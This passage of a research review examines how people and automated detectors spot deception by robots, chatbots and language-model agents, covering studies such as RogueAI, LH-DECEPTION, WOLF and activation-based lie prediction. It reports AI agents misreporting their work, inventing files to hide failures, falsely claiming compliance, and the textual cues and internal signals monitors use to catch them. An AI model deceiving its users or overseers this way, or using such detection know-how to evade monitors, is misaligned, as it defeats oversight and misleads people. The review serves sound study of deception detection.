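The researchers compared these ratings with 3.5, although the middle of the scale is 4. This barely affects the extreme ratings, but it makes the deception rating look higher than it is. The random group gave no ratings, so the low trust could be a reaction to any robot that plays tricks rather than to the adaptive rule.

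Everyone in the adaptive group said the robot's movement was intentional, whereas players in Dragan and colleagues' bottle game disagreed about whether a single feint was intentional. Twenty rounds of odd movement may have convinced the adaptive group that it was not accidental. The robot was also simulated, so stiff joints could not explain the movement. However, people could call a movement intentional without meaning that the robot intended to deceive them.

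### Deceiving an algorithm that learns

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* replaces the human viewer with a neural network that learns over 400 episodes. The network first trains on honest paths, much like the honest practice rounds in the robot games. In each episode, it receives the first 40% to 60% of a path and assigns a probability to each of five goals. It then receives the whole path and the true goal, and adjusts slightly.

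Older deceptive agents became steadily less effective against this observer. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity agent did well at first because the network had learned only from honest paths. But the agent kept taking much the same route, and by the last episode the network identified the real goal early in the path.

Letting the agent adjust after every episode too, using the network's latest guess, helped only for a while. The agent prepares for the network as it was in the last episode, but by the next episode the network has learned from that path as well, so the agent is always adjusting to an outdated version of the network.

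In the paper's own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, the agent still adjusts after each episode, but after every two episodes it also changes the settings from which those adjustments start, to do better after the network's next change. Over the 400 episodes, its paths became more varied, and the network assigned a lower probability to its real goal than to the real goal of any other agent. Its paths were slightly longer as a result.

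This agent's deception also became less effective over time. In a test, simulated pirates chased the agent to the goal that the network ranked highest. They caught every kind of agent more often as the network gained experience, but catches increased most slowly for the new method.

People appear to learn faster than the network. Viewers in Dragan and colleagues' study had largely seen through the exaggerated path by round six, while the older agents' deception declined over hundreds of episodes. People can form a rule such as "it always goes to the other one" and apply it to a layout they have never seen. The network receives only a list of positions and makes one small adjustment per episode, so it probably has to learn each route piece by piece.

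But the two tasks are too different to compare fairly. With two goals, an observer who distrusts a feint toward one knows the answer is the other, but with five goals, four possibilities remain. The viewers also named a goal, while the network gave probabilities. The paper is inconsistent about how the goal was chosen. In one place the goal changes with every episode, but in another each run seems to keep the same start and goal. If the goal stayed the same, the network could have improved partly by memorizing it rather than by learning about deceptive movement. No one has tested people on the 400-episode version.

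*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also provides evidence that human learning falls short of the ideal. Participants used feedback after each decision to learn how much to rely on different advisers. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%, but a program that combined the same information optimally would have done better.

### Learning without the answers

Learning the truth promptly after every round helped all these observers, but a real deceiver would seldom reveal it so quickly. A guard may lose sight of a robot before it reaches its destination, or discover a theft a week later and not know which robot was responsible.

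Experiments with chatbots show how much the feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and logic questions with a language model. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

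| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | Persuaded 95% | Persuaded 61% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | Persuaded 90% | Persuaded 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model less persuasive. Each student had been unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easier. But when Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that students had answered correctly and confidently, the model's earlier accuracy again affected persuasion only when students got feedback. With feedback, the model changed the minds of 67% of students if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

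Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence against it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found a similar gradual loss among people who saw misleading explanations from an AI. Their average trust was 4.1 after they had detected one misleading explanation and about 2.0 after ten in a row. A run of good explanations restored it. The decline was far slower than in Ettinger and Jehiel's game, where a lie could not be an accident and trust collapsed after one.

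Students also couldn't tell from the feedback whether the model was mistaken or deceiving them. In the first experiment, those whose model had argued for four wrong answers had learned not to rely on it, but they rated both explanations about equally, "it made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "it had instructions to mislead" at 5.9.

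## Questioning a chatbot that may be lying

Unlike someone watching a robot move, someone talking to a chatbot can ask it questions. The answers provide more evidence about whether the chatbot is honest, but they also give a dishonest chatbot more chances to mislead. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people question two chatbots and try to identify which one is deceiving them. Players succeeded in 56.6% of games, slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

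### How well people detect each other's lies

People do about as badly when judging other people. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

Someone with these rates calls 57% of statements true when only half are. This is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants, and it makes accuracy depend on how common lies are. The same person would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, but only 48% if nine in ten were lies. Most experiments use an even mix of truths and lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of that choice's effects.

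These rates give a d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, of about 0.20. Viewers who pressed the "Suspicious" button had a d′ of 1.93, but they could see a robot approaching a dangerous place, which is a clearer cue than liars usually give.

### What changes as people hear more answers

Masip, Garrido and Herrero (2006), in *Observers' decision moment in deception detection experiments*, studied when people make up their minds about whether a speaker is lying. They showed 24 students a film of a theft and interviewed each student twice, asking three questions each time and telling them to lie in one interview and tell the truth in the other. Another 54 students watched 12 of the interviews, judged each speaker, and said which of the three answers had led them to decide. Those who tended to decide later judged fewer speakers truthful (r = −.29, p = .037), but they were no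 more accurate overall (r = −.01).

This compares people who decided early with people who decided late, so it doesn't show anyone changing their mind. Street and Masip (2015), in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, used the same interviews but had 83 students judge each speaker after every answer. The students judged 61% of speakers truthful after the first answer, 56% after the second and 54% after the third. They grew more doubtful of honest speakers as well as liars, so their overall accuracy stayed the same.

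People's belief in the speakers also fell when Street and Masip played the answers in reverse order, so the speakers had not simply become less convincing. In another experiment, belief fell even when each clip lasted only eight seconds, so the drop did not depend on how long people had listened. Street and Masip conclude that judging the same person repeatedly lowers belief, probably because people compare the answers and look for contradictions. Judgments shifted more towards "lying" for speakers whom a separate group had rated as inconsistent.

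However, consistency did little to distinguish honest speakers from liars. Average consistency ratings for the two groups differed by only 0.21 on a seven-point scale, and Street and Masip's text and figures contradict each other on which group seemed more consistent.

The answers people are allowed to give also affect how often they call a statement a lie. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Are You Hiding Something From Me?*, had 79 students judge speakers, and let half of them answer "unsure". Those students called 33% of the statements lies and 50% truths. Students who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" called 46% lies and 54% truths. Some of the extra accusations therefore probably came from students who were undecided.

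Forcing people to choose can also make them believe a claim. In *Descartes Versus Spinoza* (2015), Street and Richardson found that people leaned towards "true" early on when they had to choose between true and false, but not when they could say they were undecided.

Listeners' early belief in a speaker is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues' path experiment, in which people misread even the honest agent early on, because the tasks were different. Listeners judged whether a speaker was honest, and they could simply accept what the speaker said. Liu and colleagues' participants had to work out a destination that the agent had not told them, so someone who trusted the agent completely could still name the wrong place.

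The listeners also knew that some speakers would lie, and they still tended to believe them. This is some evidence that a warning alone doesn't make people suspicious from the start, although Liu and colleagues' participants saw a larger share of deceivers.

### Two chatbots, one with permission to lie

Candussio and colleagues ran their game for three days at an Italian science festival. The player is a detective investigating one of three cases: an offensive email, a theft of bank passwords, or a break-in at a research laboratory by a villain disguised as a superhero. Two chatbots are suspects, and the player knows that exactly one of them may lie. The player can ask each up to four questions, then "shuts off" one and learns whether it was the deceiver. Neither chatbot has access to the other's conversation.

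Both chatbots run on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and have instructions to persuade the detective to spare them. The honest one must always tell the truth. The deceiver may lie when it helps, but is warned that getting caught is a risk.

Players can't catch the deceiver with logic alone, because it can also tell the truth. In a well-known riddle, a traveller can find the safe door by asking either of two guards which door the other would call safe, but this works only because one guard always lies and the other never does.

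The honest chatbot also has reasons to withhold information. In the bank case, it was switched off at about the time of the theft, finds this embarrassing, and should mention it only if the detective asks about that period. In the superhero case, it has to protect secret research. A player who takes reluctance as a sign of guilt could easily shut off the wrong chatbot.

Players finished 415 of the 467 games they started and found the deceiver in 235 of the finished games, or about 57%. This is reliably better than chance, with a 95% range of about 52% to 61%.

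Choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one alone, so the players' 56.6% isn't directly comparable with Bond and DePaulo's 54%. Someone with Bond and DePaulo's d′ of 0.20 would pick the liar out of a pair about 56% of the time, so players were about as good at detecting a lying chatbot as people generally are at detecting a lying person. Players could ask questions, unlike observers in studies such as Masip and colleagues', but this didn't noticeably help them.

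Accuracy was 59.9% in the email case, 55.4% in the bank case and 46.7% in the superhero case. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the superhero case harder, but the differences between the cases could be due to chance (p = .14).

### What players asked

Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of questions players asked. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average for all players. Those who asked six were the most accurate, but there were only 36 such games.

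Players decided when to stop, so this doesn't prove that extra questions are useless. Someone who caught an obvious lie could stop after two questions, while a confused player might use all eight. If so, the long games would include more of the difficult cases, which could hide any benefit from asking more. Researchers could test whether extra questions help by assigning the number of questions at random.

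In 64.8% of games, players put much the same questions to both chatbots. This seems sensible, but the questions overlapped about as much in games that players lost as in games they won (p = .23). Other approaches did no better:

| What the player did | Share of games | Correct in these games | Correct in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused a chatbot directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact in the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
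| Asked a hypothetical question like the one in the riddle | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Candussio and colleagues offer two explanations for the low accuracy in games with accusations: players who accuse a chatbot may already have made up their minds and be looking for confirmation, and an accusation gives the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may also have resorted to accusations when they were making no progress, in which case the accusations did not cause the low accuracy. A standard test on the numbers of games gives a p-value of about .06, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

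### The signs in the answers

Candussio and colleagues then compared the two chatbots' writing by counting words, question marks, ellipses, and hedges such as "perhaps" and "I don't remember".

| Average per answer | Honest chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedges | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
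| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

All the differences except the one for ellipses were statistically significant (p < .001), although the tests treated answers from the same game as independent. The deceiver asked the detective three times as many questions. A suspect who answers a question with a question can avoid giving information while still appearing cooperative.

The researchers used these measures in a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each difference between the chatbots by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability that a particular chatbot is the deceiver. The regression identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games. Returned questions had the largest weight (1.33), followed by hedges (0.96), ellipses (0.78) and word count (−0.61, negative because fewer words suggested deception). The size of the word-count weight suggests that the measures were on a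 common scale. If so, a difference of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a chatbot was the deceiver by about 3.8 for more returned questions and 1.8 for fewer words.

Players understandably missed a difference of four words in 75. The hedges were also less obvious in a single game than in a table. If a player gets three answers from each chatbot, and each answer is independent, the honest chatbot will hedge at least once in 42% of games at the rates above. A player who picked the chatbot with more hedging answers, and guessed when there was a tie, would be right about 64% of the time.

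Players also seem to have focused on what the chatbots claimed, asking about times and access logs and trying to catch them in a contradiction, but the most useful signs were in how the chatbots answered. One such sign was answering a question with another question, which can pass for ordinary politeness, especially from a chatbot.

Researchers have long disagreed about why people are poor at detecting lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests whether this is because people rely on the wrong signs or because liars give few useful ones. The deceiver in RogueAI did give useful signs, so a lack of them can't fully explain the players' mistakes.

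However, Candussio and colleagues only inferred from the low accuracy that players ignored the signs; they did not measure it. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* describes a more direct method, correlating each sign with people's judgements, and the data needed to do this for these players already exist. If players tended to shut off the chatbot that hedged more, they must have been responding to hedges or to something that went with them, even if other impressions then led them to the wrong choice.

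### The classifier's head start

The regression had advantages that no player had. It learned from more than 300 games with the answers attached, and the games it was tested on had the same three cases, language model and instructions. The players at the festival had no training beyond the rules. Candussio and colleagues did test the regression only on games it had not been trained on. They trained it on four-fifths of the games, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every game.

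The instructions probably produced some of the signs. In all three cases, they told the deceiver to divert the conversation if the detective asked how it had sent the email or what it had been doing at the time, and replying with a question is an easy way to do that. They also told the honest chatbot to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. The regression may therefore detect the effects of these particular instructions more than deception in general.

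Candussio and colleagues also compared the chatbots' answers across all the games before building the regression from the same measures, which may have given the regression a further small advantage. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to other models, languages or cases.

They also tried picking the chatbot that used fewer words, a rule that needs almost no training. It was right in 60.8% of games. That is only about 17 more games than the players won, which could easily be chance.

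A fairer comparison would train the regression on two of the cases and test it on the third. Researchers could also give people 20 practice games, with the answers shown, before the scored games. If players started to notice returned questions after this practice, inexperience would explain much of the gap.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Players shut off the honest chatbot in 43.4% of games. This is not a false-alarm rate, because players knew that one of the two chatbots was the deceiver and had to shut one off, even if they thought both seemed honest or distrusted both. The figure measures how often players found the honest chatbot more suspicious than the deceiver, not how often they would have suspected it if it had been the only chatbot in the game.

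Measuring that would require players to question a single chatbot that might or might not be deceptive. They would also need an "unsure" option, because many of Street and Richardson's students chose it instead of calling a speaker a liar.

The game also does not record what players believed after each answer. The accusations in the transcripts are the closest substitute. Candussio and colleagues could check at which question players first accused a chatbot, and whether that chatbot was the honest one. But some players will have accused a chatbot just to see how it reacted, and many suspicious players will have kept quiet.

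### Asking for beliefs after every message

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs throughout a conversation with a persuasive language model, gpt-5. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. The model then argued for the opposite side, usually in four messages, and participants rated the statement again after each one.

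Moore and colleagues sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In a group of 44 people, beliefs moved by only about 4 points on average. In the other 40, they moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. Averaging all 84 would have given a moderate change that few of them made. However, the sorting method always produces however many groups researchers choose, and the researchers say these groups mainly reflect how far people moved in total.

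People rated the statement, not the model's honesty, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the partial drift back was the beginning of suspicion. They may also have thought of a counterargument or felt that they had gone too far.

The same method would fill the gap in RogueAI if players rated, after each answer, how likely each chatbot was to be the deceiver. Suppose a player's rating for the real deceiver rises from 50 to 80 after it dodges a question, then drops to 40 when it denies an accusation. The final verdict would record only a mistake, but the ratings would show that the player had suspected the right chatbot until the denial changed their mind. The ratings would also show whether the useful evidence came early, and whether players who asked more questions became more accurate or only more confident.

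Repeated questions can change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Moore and colleagues warn that such questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Street and Masip found that people who judged a speaker repeatedly came to believe the speaker less. A second group of players who gave only a final verdict would show how much the repeated ratings had affected the outcome.

Players would also need to rate each chatbot separately. If they used a single slider running from one chatbot to the other, a player who lost trust in both equally wouldn't move it.

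### Conversations without a deceiver to find

RogueAI's players knew from the start that one chatbot could lie, but people who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually expect this. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw notes during the conversation that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim than those of people who saw no notes, and they rated the model as less ethical and less well-intentioned.

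The notes told people what to suspect, so the experiment is weak evidence of how soon they would have suspected it by themselves. The pilot study is more informative. Its 12 participants often recognised an early version of the model as manipulative without help, and the researchers had to make it subtler. One participant suspected a hidden motive before they could identify the trick, and described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Everyone in the main experiment talked to a manipulative model, so Smith and colleagues can't say whether such notes would also make people distrust an honest one.

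People reading a finished transcript can do much better than RogueAI's players, but it depends on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), individual participants correctly answered about 78% of one set of deception problems, 73% of another and 44% of a third. The third set came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents try to secretly complete a harmful task while doing ordinary work. The language model GPT-5-mini scored higher than the individual participants on all three sets.

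Xu and colleagues also tried splitting the hardest problems into smaller questions. This helped people with some other kinds of task but not with deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone. This part of the study had only about 30 deception problems, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) reports that a language model reading transcripts of Mafia, a party game with secret roles, had more trouble identifying the villains when they were language models than when they were humans. Because the judge wasn't human, the result doesn't show that people would also find language models harder to catch.

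### What makes a dialogue seem deceptive to people

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, looked for a measure of deception that agrees with human opinion. They had 20 people rate 60 dialogues between language models from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The dialogues included a seller describing a house and a charity worker asking for a donation. The researchers then compared these ratings with five automatic measures:

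| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are at the end than at the start | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | The share of the speaker's messages that a judging model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | The share of messages that contain false information | 0.609 |
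| Deception rating | The judging model's average rating of each message | 0.584 |

To see how belief misalignment works, suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is spacious and a 50% chance that it has a garage. Each belief is 0.5 away from the truth, for a total of 1.0. After two messages from the seller, the buyer is 90% sure that the house is spacious and still undecided about the garage, so the total is 1.4. Dividing the increase of 0.4 by the two messages gives a score of 0.2. If the seller had instead admitted that there was no garage, the score would have gone down, whereas deceptive regret would have counted the buyer's change of mind as deception.

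The two highest-ranked measures are based on the listener's beliefs, while the other three evaluate the speaker's messages one at a time. People therefore seem to judge a dialogue more by how much it misleads the listener than by how many falsehoods it contains. The simulation value in the path studies also depends on what the observer believes.

With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.788 and 0.738 is too small to show which measure is better. The listener was also a program, and another model estimated its beliefs. The human raters only read the dialogues, so their ratings show what people call deceptive when someone else is the target.

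A high score on belief misalignment doesn't mean the listener would have suspected anything. In RogueAI, a chatbot that answered every question with another question might leave the player's beliefs about the crime unchanged and score zero, but it would probably look more suspicious than one that told a single convincing lie.

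## Automated lie detectors and the people who use them

A person questioning a chatbot has to judge its answers while thinking of the next question, and often has nothing to compare them with. A program can read the complete record afterwards, learn from hundreds of cases where the right answer is known (as the word-counting regression in the RogueAI study did), or measure activity inside the language model that its messages don't show. Most tests of these programs involve no people. When people do take part, they either check the program's work or decide whether to accept its verdict.

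### An auditor that reads the whole record

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor that looks for deception in long working relationships. One language model, the performer, does 14 consulting tasks for a fictional start-up. Another, the supervisor, gives feedback on each attempt and keeps a running score of how much it trusts the performer. About half of the tasks include an awkward event, such as investors threatening to withdraw, that gives the performer a reason to cover up problems. After the last task, GPT-5 audits the record one round at a time.

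The auditor receives each round along with the complete history and a set of rules. It reports whether the round was deceptive, the type of deception, its seriousness, and the passages that support the verdict. The rules require a plausible intention to mislead for advantage, so a simple arithmetic error shouldn't count as deception.

In one run, the supervisor told the performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to cite only files supplied for the current task, or to name the round that any other file came from. Two rounds later, Gemini wrote that it had "internalized" the requirements for traceable citations, then broke the same rule again. A reader who saw only that message would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

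The complete history also includes later rounds. If the performer quietly corrects a figure in round nine, the auditor may take this as a sign that the performer already knew in round five that the figure was wrong. An observer in round five could not have had that evidence. The auditor's verdicts therefore show when the deception happened, but not when an observer first had enough evidence to suspect it.

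Xu and colleagues also ran an auditor that saw only the single step after each event. It flagged fewer steps as deceptive:

| Performer | Auditor saw one step | Auditor saw the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The average difference is 7.1 percentage points. The researchers treat the extra cases as deception visible only in the history, but some may be false alarms, because a longer record contains more apparent contradictions. The two auditors may also have judged different sets of rounds, since one looked only at steps that followed an event.

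Experts checked the full-history auditor twice. First, one expert spent three hours on a single 16-round record and disagreed with the auditor once, about a target the performer had proposed without a source, which the auditor labelled falsification and the expert thought was innocent. Three experts then labelled 155 rounds from ten records. Their agreement with the auditor, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.732 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). If the experts and the auditor each flagged about half of the rounds, they agreed on about 87% of them. This is good evidence that the auditor's labels are close to an expert reader's, but it doesn't show that either is right about what the performer intended.

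The supervisor is the closest thing in this study to a person in the conversation, but it is also a program, and it was instructed to watch for deception. Across the 11 models tested as performers, more deception generally went with less trust (a correlation of about −0.80, calculated from the published averages). But the auditor flagged gpt-oss-120b in 76% of rounds and GPT-4o in 64%, while the supervisor trusted GPT-4o far less, scoring it −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.18 for gpt-oss-120b.

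### Signals inside a model before it lies

An auditor of this kind needs a finished record, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to predict deception before it appeared. They gave a language model, Qwen3-14B, tasks that it couldn't complete properly because, for example, a tool was broken or a file was missing. A run was honest if the model reported the problem and deceptive if it hid it, for instance by inventing a file. The researchers identified the first step that revealed whether a run was honest or deceptive, and gave their detectors only the model's internal activity from earlier steps. They trained the detectors on 1,500 runs and tested them on another 500, half of them honest.

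They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for raising an alarm drops. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two deceptive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest cases score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. RogueAI's players faced a similar test when they had to pick the deceiver out of a pair.

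The detectors' AUROC was 89.4% when they read every step before the decisive one, and 90.4% when the researchers left out the last seven of those steps. But these windows are counted back from the decisive step, and nobody watching a live agent knows when that step will come. Li and colleagues therefore also tested eight detectors on the first step alone, then on the first two, and so on. Their average AUROC was 51.2% after one step and 80.0% after ten.

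These results suggest that a run contains almost no evidence of a coming lie at the start, and that evidence builds up as the agent tries things and fails. If so, anyone who suspected a lie at the first step would be guessing. But the detectors had learned from longer stretches of activity, and the researchers did not retrain them for the first step, so a detector trained for that step might find more. The researchers also set the model to always choose its most probable next word, so the same task should normally end the same way. The task itself may therefore contain clues that these detectors missed.

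Some of the rise to 80% may come from a change in which runs were tested. Only runs whose decisive step came after the tenth can supply ten early steps, so the short runs drop out, and long runs may be easier to classify. The results from the backward windows fit this explanation. Only long runs can supply the window that leaves out the last seven steps, and all eight detectors scored between 88.7% and 91.4% on it, compared with 78.2% to 89.4% on the full window.

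An early signal also doesn't mean that the agent has already decided to lie. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the labels record what the agent did, not what it intended. A teacher who knows that a student has lost the notes for an essay could predict that the student is more likely to invent a source, before the student has thought of doing so. Some of the signal may be present in the agent's visible steps, because a model's internal activity reflects everything it has read and written so far. The researchers did not compare their detectors with a person or program that read only those steps.

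In a further experiment, a detector flagged runs likely to become deceptive, and the researchers shifted the model's internal activity in those runs towards the pattern typical of honest runs. The detector flagged 216 of the 250 runs that would have been deceptive (86%) and 48 of the 250 that would have been honest (19%). At those rates, if only one run in 20 were deceptive, about four in five flags would be false alarms. The shift made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, which suggests that this activity influences what the agent does, but it also made 13 of the 48 honest runs deceptive.

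### Language models that suspect one another

The language models in *WOLF* have to judge one another during the conversation, from words alone, as people do. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who secretly eliminate the others at night, and every day the group debates and can vote someone out. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players rate how suspicious it seemed. Each player's suspicion score for a speaker then changes by the rule mentioned earlier:

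new score = 0.7 × current rating + 0.3 × old score

Suppose a player starts with a score of 0.5 for a speaker, then gives the speaker's next three statements ratings of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4:

| Statement | Rating | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.74 | 0.50 |

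The third statement makes up 70% of the final score, the second 21%, the first about 6%, and the starting score less than 3%. When a speaker contradicts something they said several statements earlier, that earlier statement has almost no influence on the score.

The players were poor at detecting deception. According to the published counts, they flagged 702 of 1,228 deceptive statements (57%) and 213 of 483 honest ones (44%). That gives a d′ of about 0.33, not far above the 0.20 for people judging other people. The AUROC of their suspicion ratings was between 0.55 and 0.58, depending on the role. *WOLF* reports that 71% to 73% of accusations were correct, but 72% of the statements in the counts were deceptive, so a player who flagged every statement would have been right about as often.

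These figures are only a rough guide. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 52%, but its counts give 57%. It also puts the number of statements at 324 in one place and 7,320 in another. The only record of which statements were deceptive is what each speaker admitted. Even ordinary villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, apparently often because they had hedged or left something out.

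Players also suspected allies who, like some of the honest chatbots in RogueAI, had good reasons to be secretive. The seer secretly learns one player's role each night, and the doctor secretly protects someone. Average suspicion was 55% for the seer and 61% for the doctor, compared with 53% for werewolves. Suspicion of the seer was 57% before it revealed what it knew and 49% afterwards.

Suspicion of the werewolves grew from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed at around 45%. From the third round on, the two levels were clearly different. But this was of little practical use, because the werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers won ten.

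### A program guessing the villains in human and AI games

*Hidden in Plain Text* uses a detector that doesn't take part in the game. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, which has much the same rules as Werewolf, and named the two players it thought were the mafia. In 35 of the games all the players were GPT-4o, and in 28 they were people. The researchers removed any mention of players' roles and gave the detector the transcript up to the end of each day. The table shows how often it named at least one of the two correctly:

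| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector correctly identified both mafia players in 8% of the AI transcripts and 13% of the human ones. The researchers conclude that language models deceive better than people do. But the difference between 52% and 59% could easily be chance (p is about .37, even counting each transcript as a separate game), and on day 4 the order reverses.

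The conversations also differed greatly in length. AI messages averaged 110 words and human messages averaged six. An AI game ran to nearly 30,000 words, compared with about 430 for a human game. The detector may have had more trouble with the AI games because the innocent players wrote in the same long-winded style as the mafia, rather than because the mafia lied more skilfully.

The improvement from day to day is clearer, and it fits the rise in suspicion of the werewolves. Part of the improvement comes from elimination, because anyone the mafia killed at night is innocent. By day 3, two such deaths would raise a sensible guesser's success rate in a ten-player game from 38% to 46%. The detector reached 69% in the AI games, so it must also have used information from the conversations or the votes.

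### What people do with a program's verdict

In all of these studies, people at most checked a program's labels or supplied transcripts. Two other experiments measured what happens when a person receives a program's verdict and then makes the final decision. Both used lies written by people, not by AI agents.

In the first study, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), participants each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Another 2,040 people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. A correct answer earned the judge 50 pence, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

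Some judges worked alone and some saw the verdict of a trained algorithm. Others could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and 31% of them did. The published percentages give these results:

| Who decided | Lies called lies | True statements called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Judges who all saw the verdict | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Judges who could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% | 51% |
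| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Judges who worked alone seldom accused anyone, even though they knew that half of the statements were lies. Showing every judge the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the share of lies they caught and hardly changed the share of honest authors they accused. These judges accepted 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. Their caution made them less accurate than the algorithm, but it also protected honest authors, because the algorithm would have accused nearly half of them.

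People who bought the verdict accepted 85% of the algorithm's accusations. They don't seem to have been more inclined to accuse people in the first place. In another group, judges who asked for the verdict and then learned that it was unavailable accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% for judges who hadn't asked, a difference that could be chance (p = .07). Judges were more likely to ask if they thought the algorithm was better at the task than they were. A lie detector may therefore most influence people who already believe in it.

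### Why people overruled an accurate model

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, varied the accuracy and apparent confidence of a simulated AI lie detector. They had 373 people each judge ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. A slider beside each account showed the AI's supposed verdict, from −50 for a certain lie to +50 for a certain truth, and participants answered on the same scale. The researchers generated the verdicts from the known answers rather than with an AI, so that 89% were correct for one group and 54% for the other.

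People who used the accurate model reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for people who used the poor model. On its own, the accurate model scored 0.90 and the poor one 0.54, so people with the accurate model would have done better by copying all its verdicts.

Participants must also have reversed some of the model's verdicts instead of just softening them. Given a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen true account, the model would classify both correctly about 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89). If participants had always stayed on the model's side of the scale, they would have ranked all of these pairs correctly, and their AUROC could not have been below 0.79.

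Participants resisted accusations of lying the most. On a 100-point version of the scale, they moved "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards the truth and "true" verdicts only 5 points towards a lie. They moved confident accusations further than hesitant ones, and accusations from the poor model further than those from the accurate one. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to follow an accurate model more closely when it was confident.

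Part of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose a participant ignores the model and rates every account at 55 out of 100. They would move the model's score by 10 points for a hesitant accusation scored at 45, and by 50 points for a confident one scored at 5. So we can't tell from the average shifts whether people distrusted confident accusations or gave all the verdicts too little weight. If they also leaned towards believing the accounts, as truth bias predicts, they would have moved accusations further than "true" verdicts.

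The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Ignoring confident accusations therefore did no more harm than ignoring hesitant ones. It would do more harm with a real model whose confidence reflected its accuracy.

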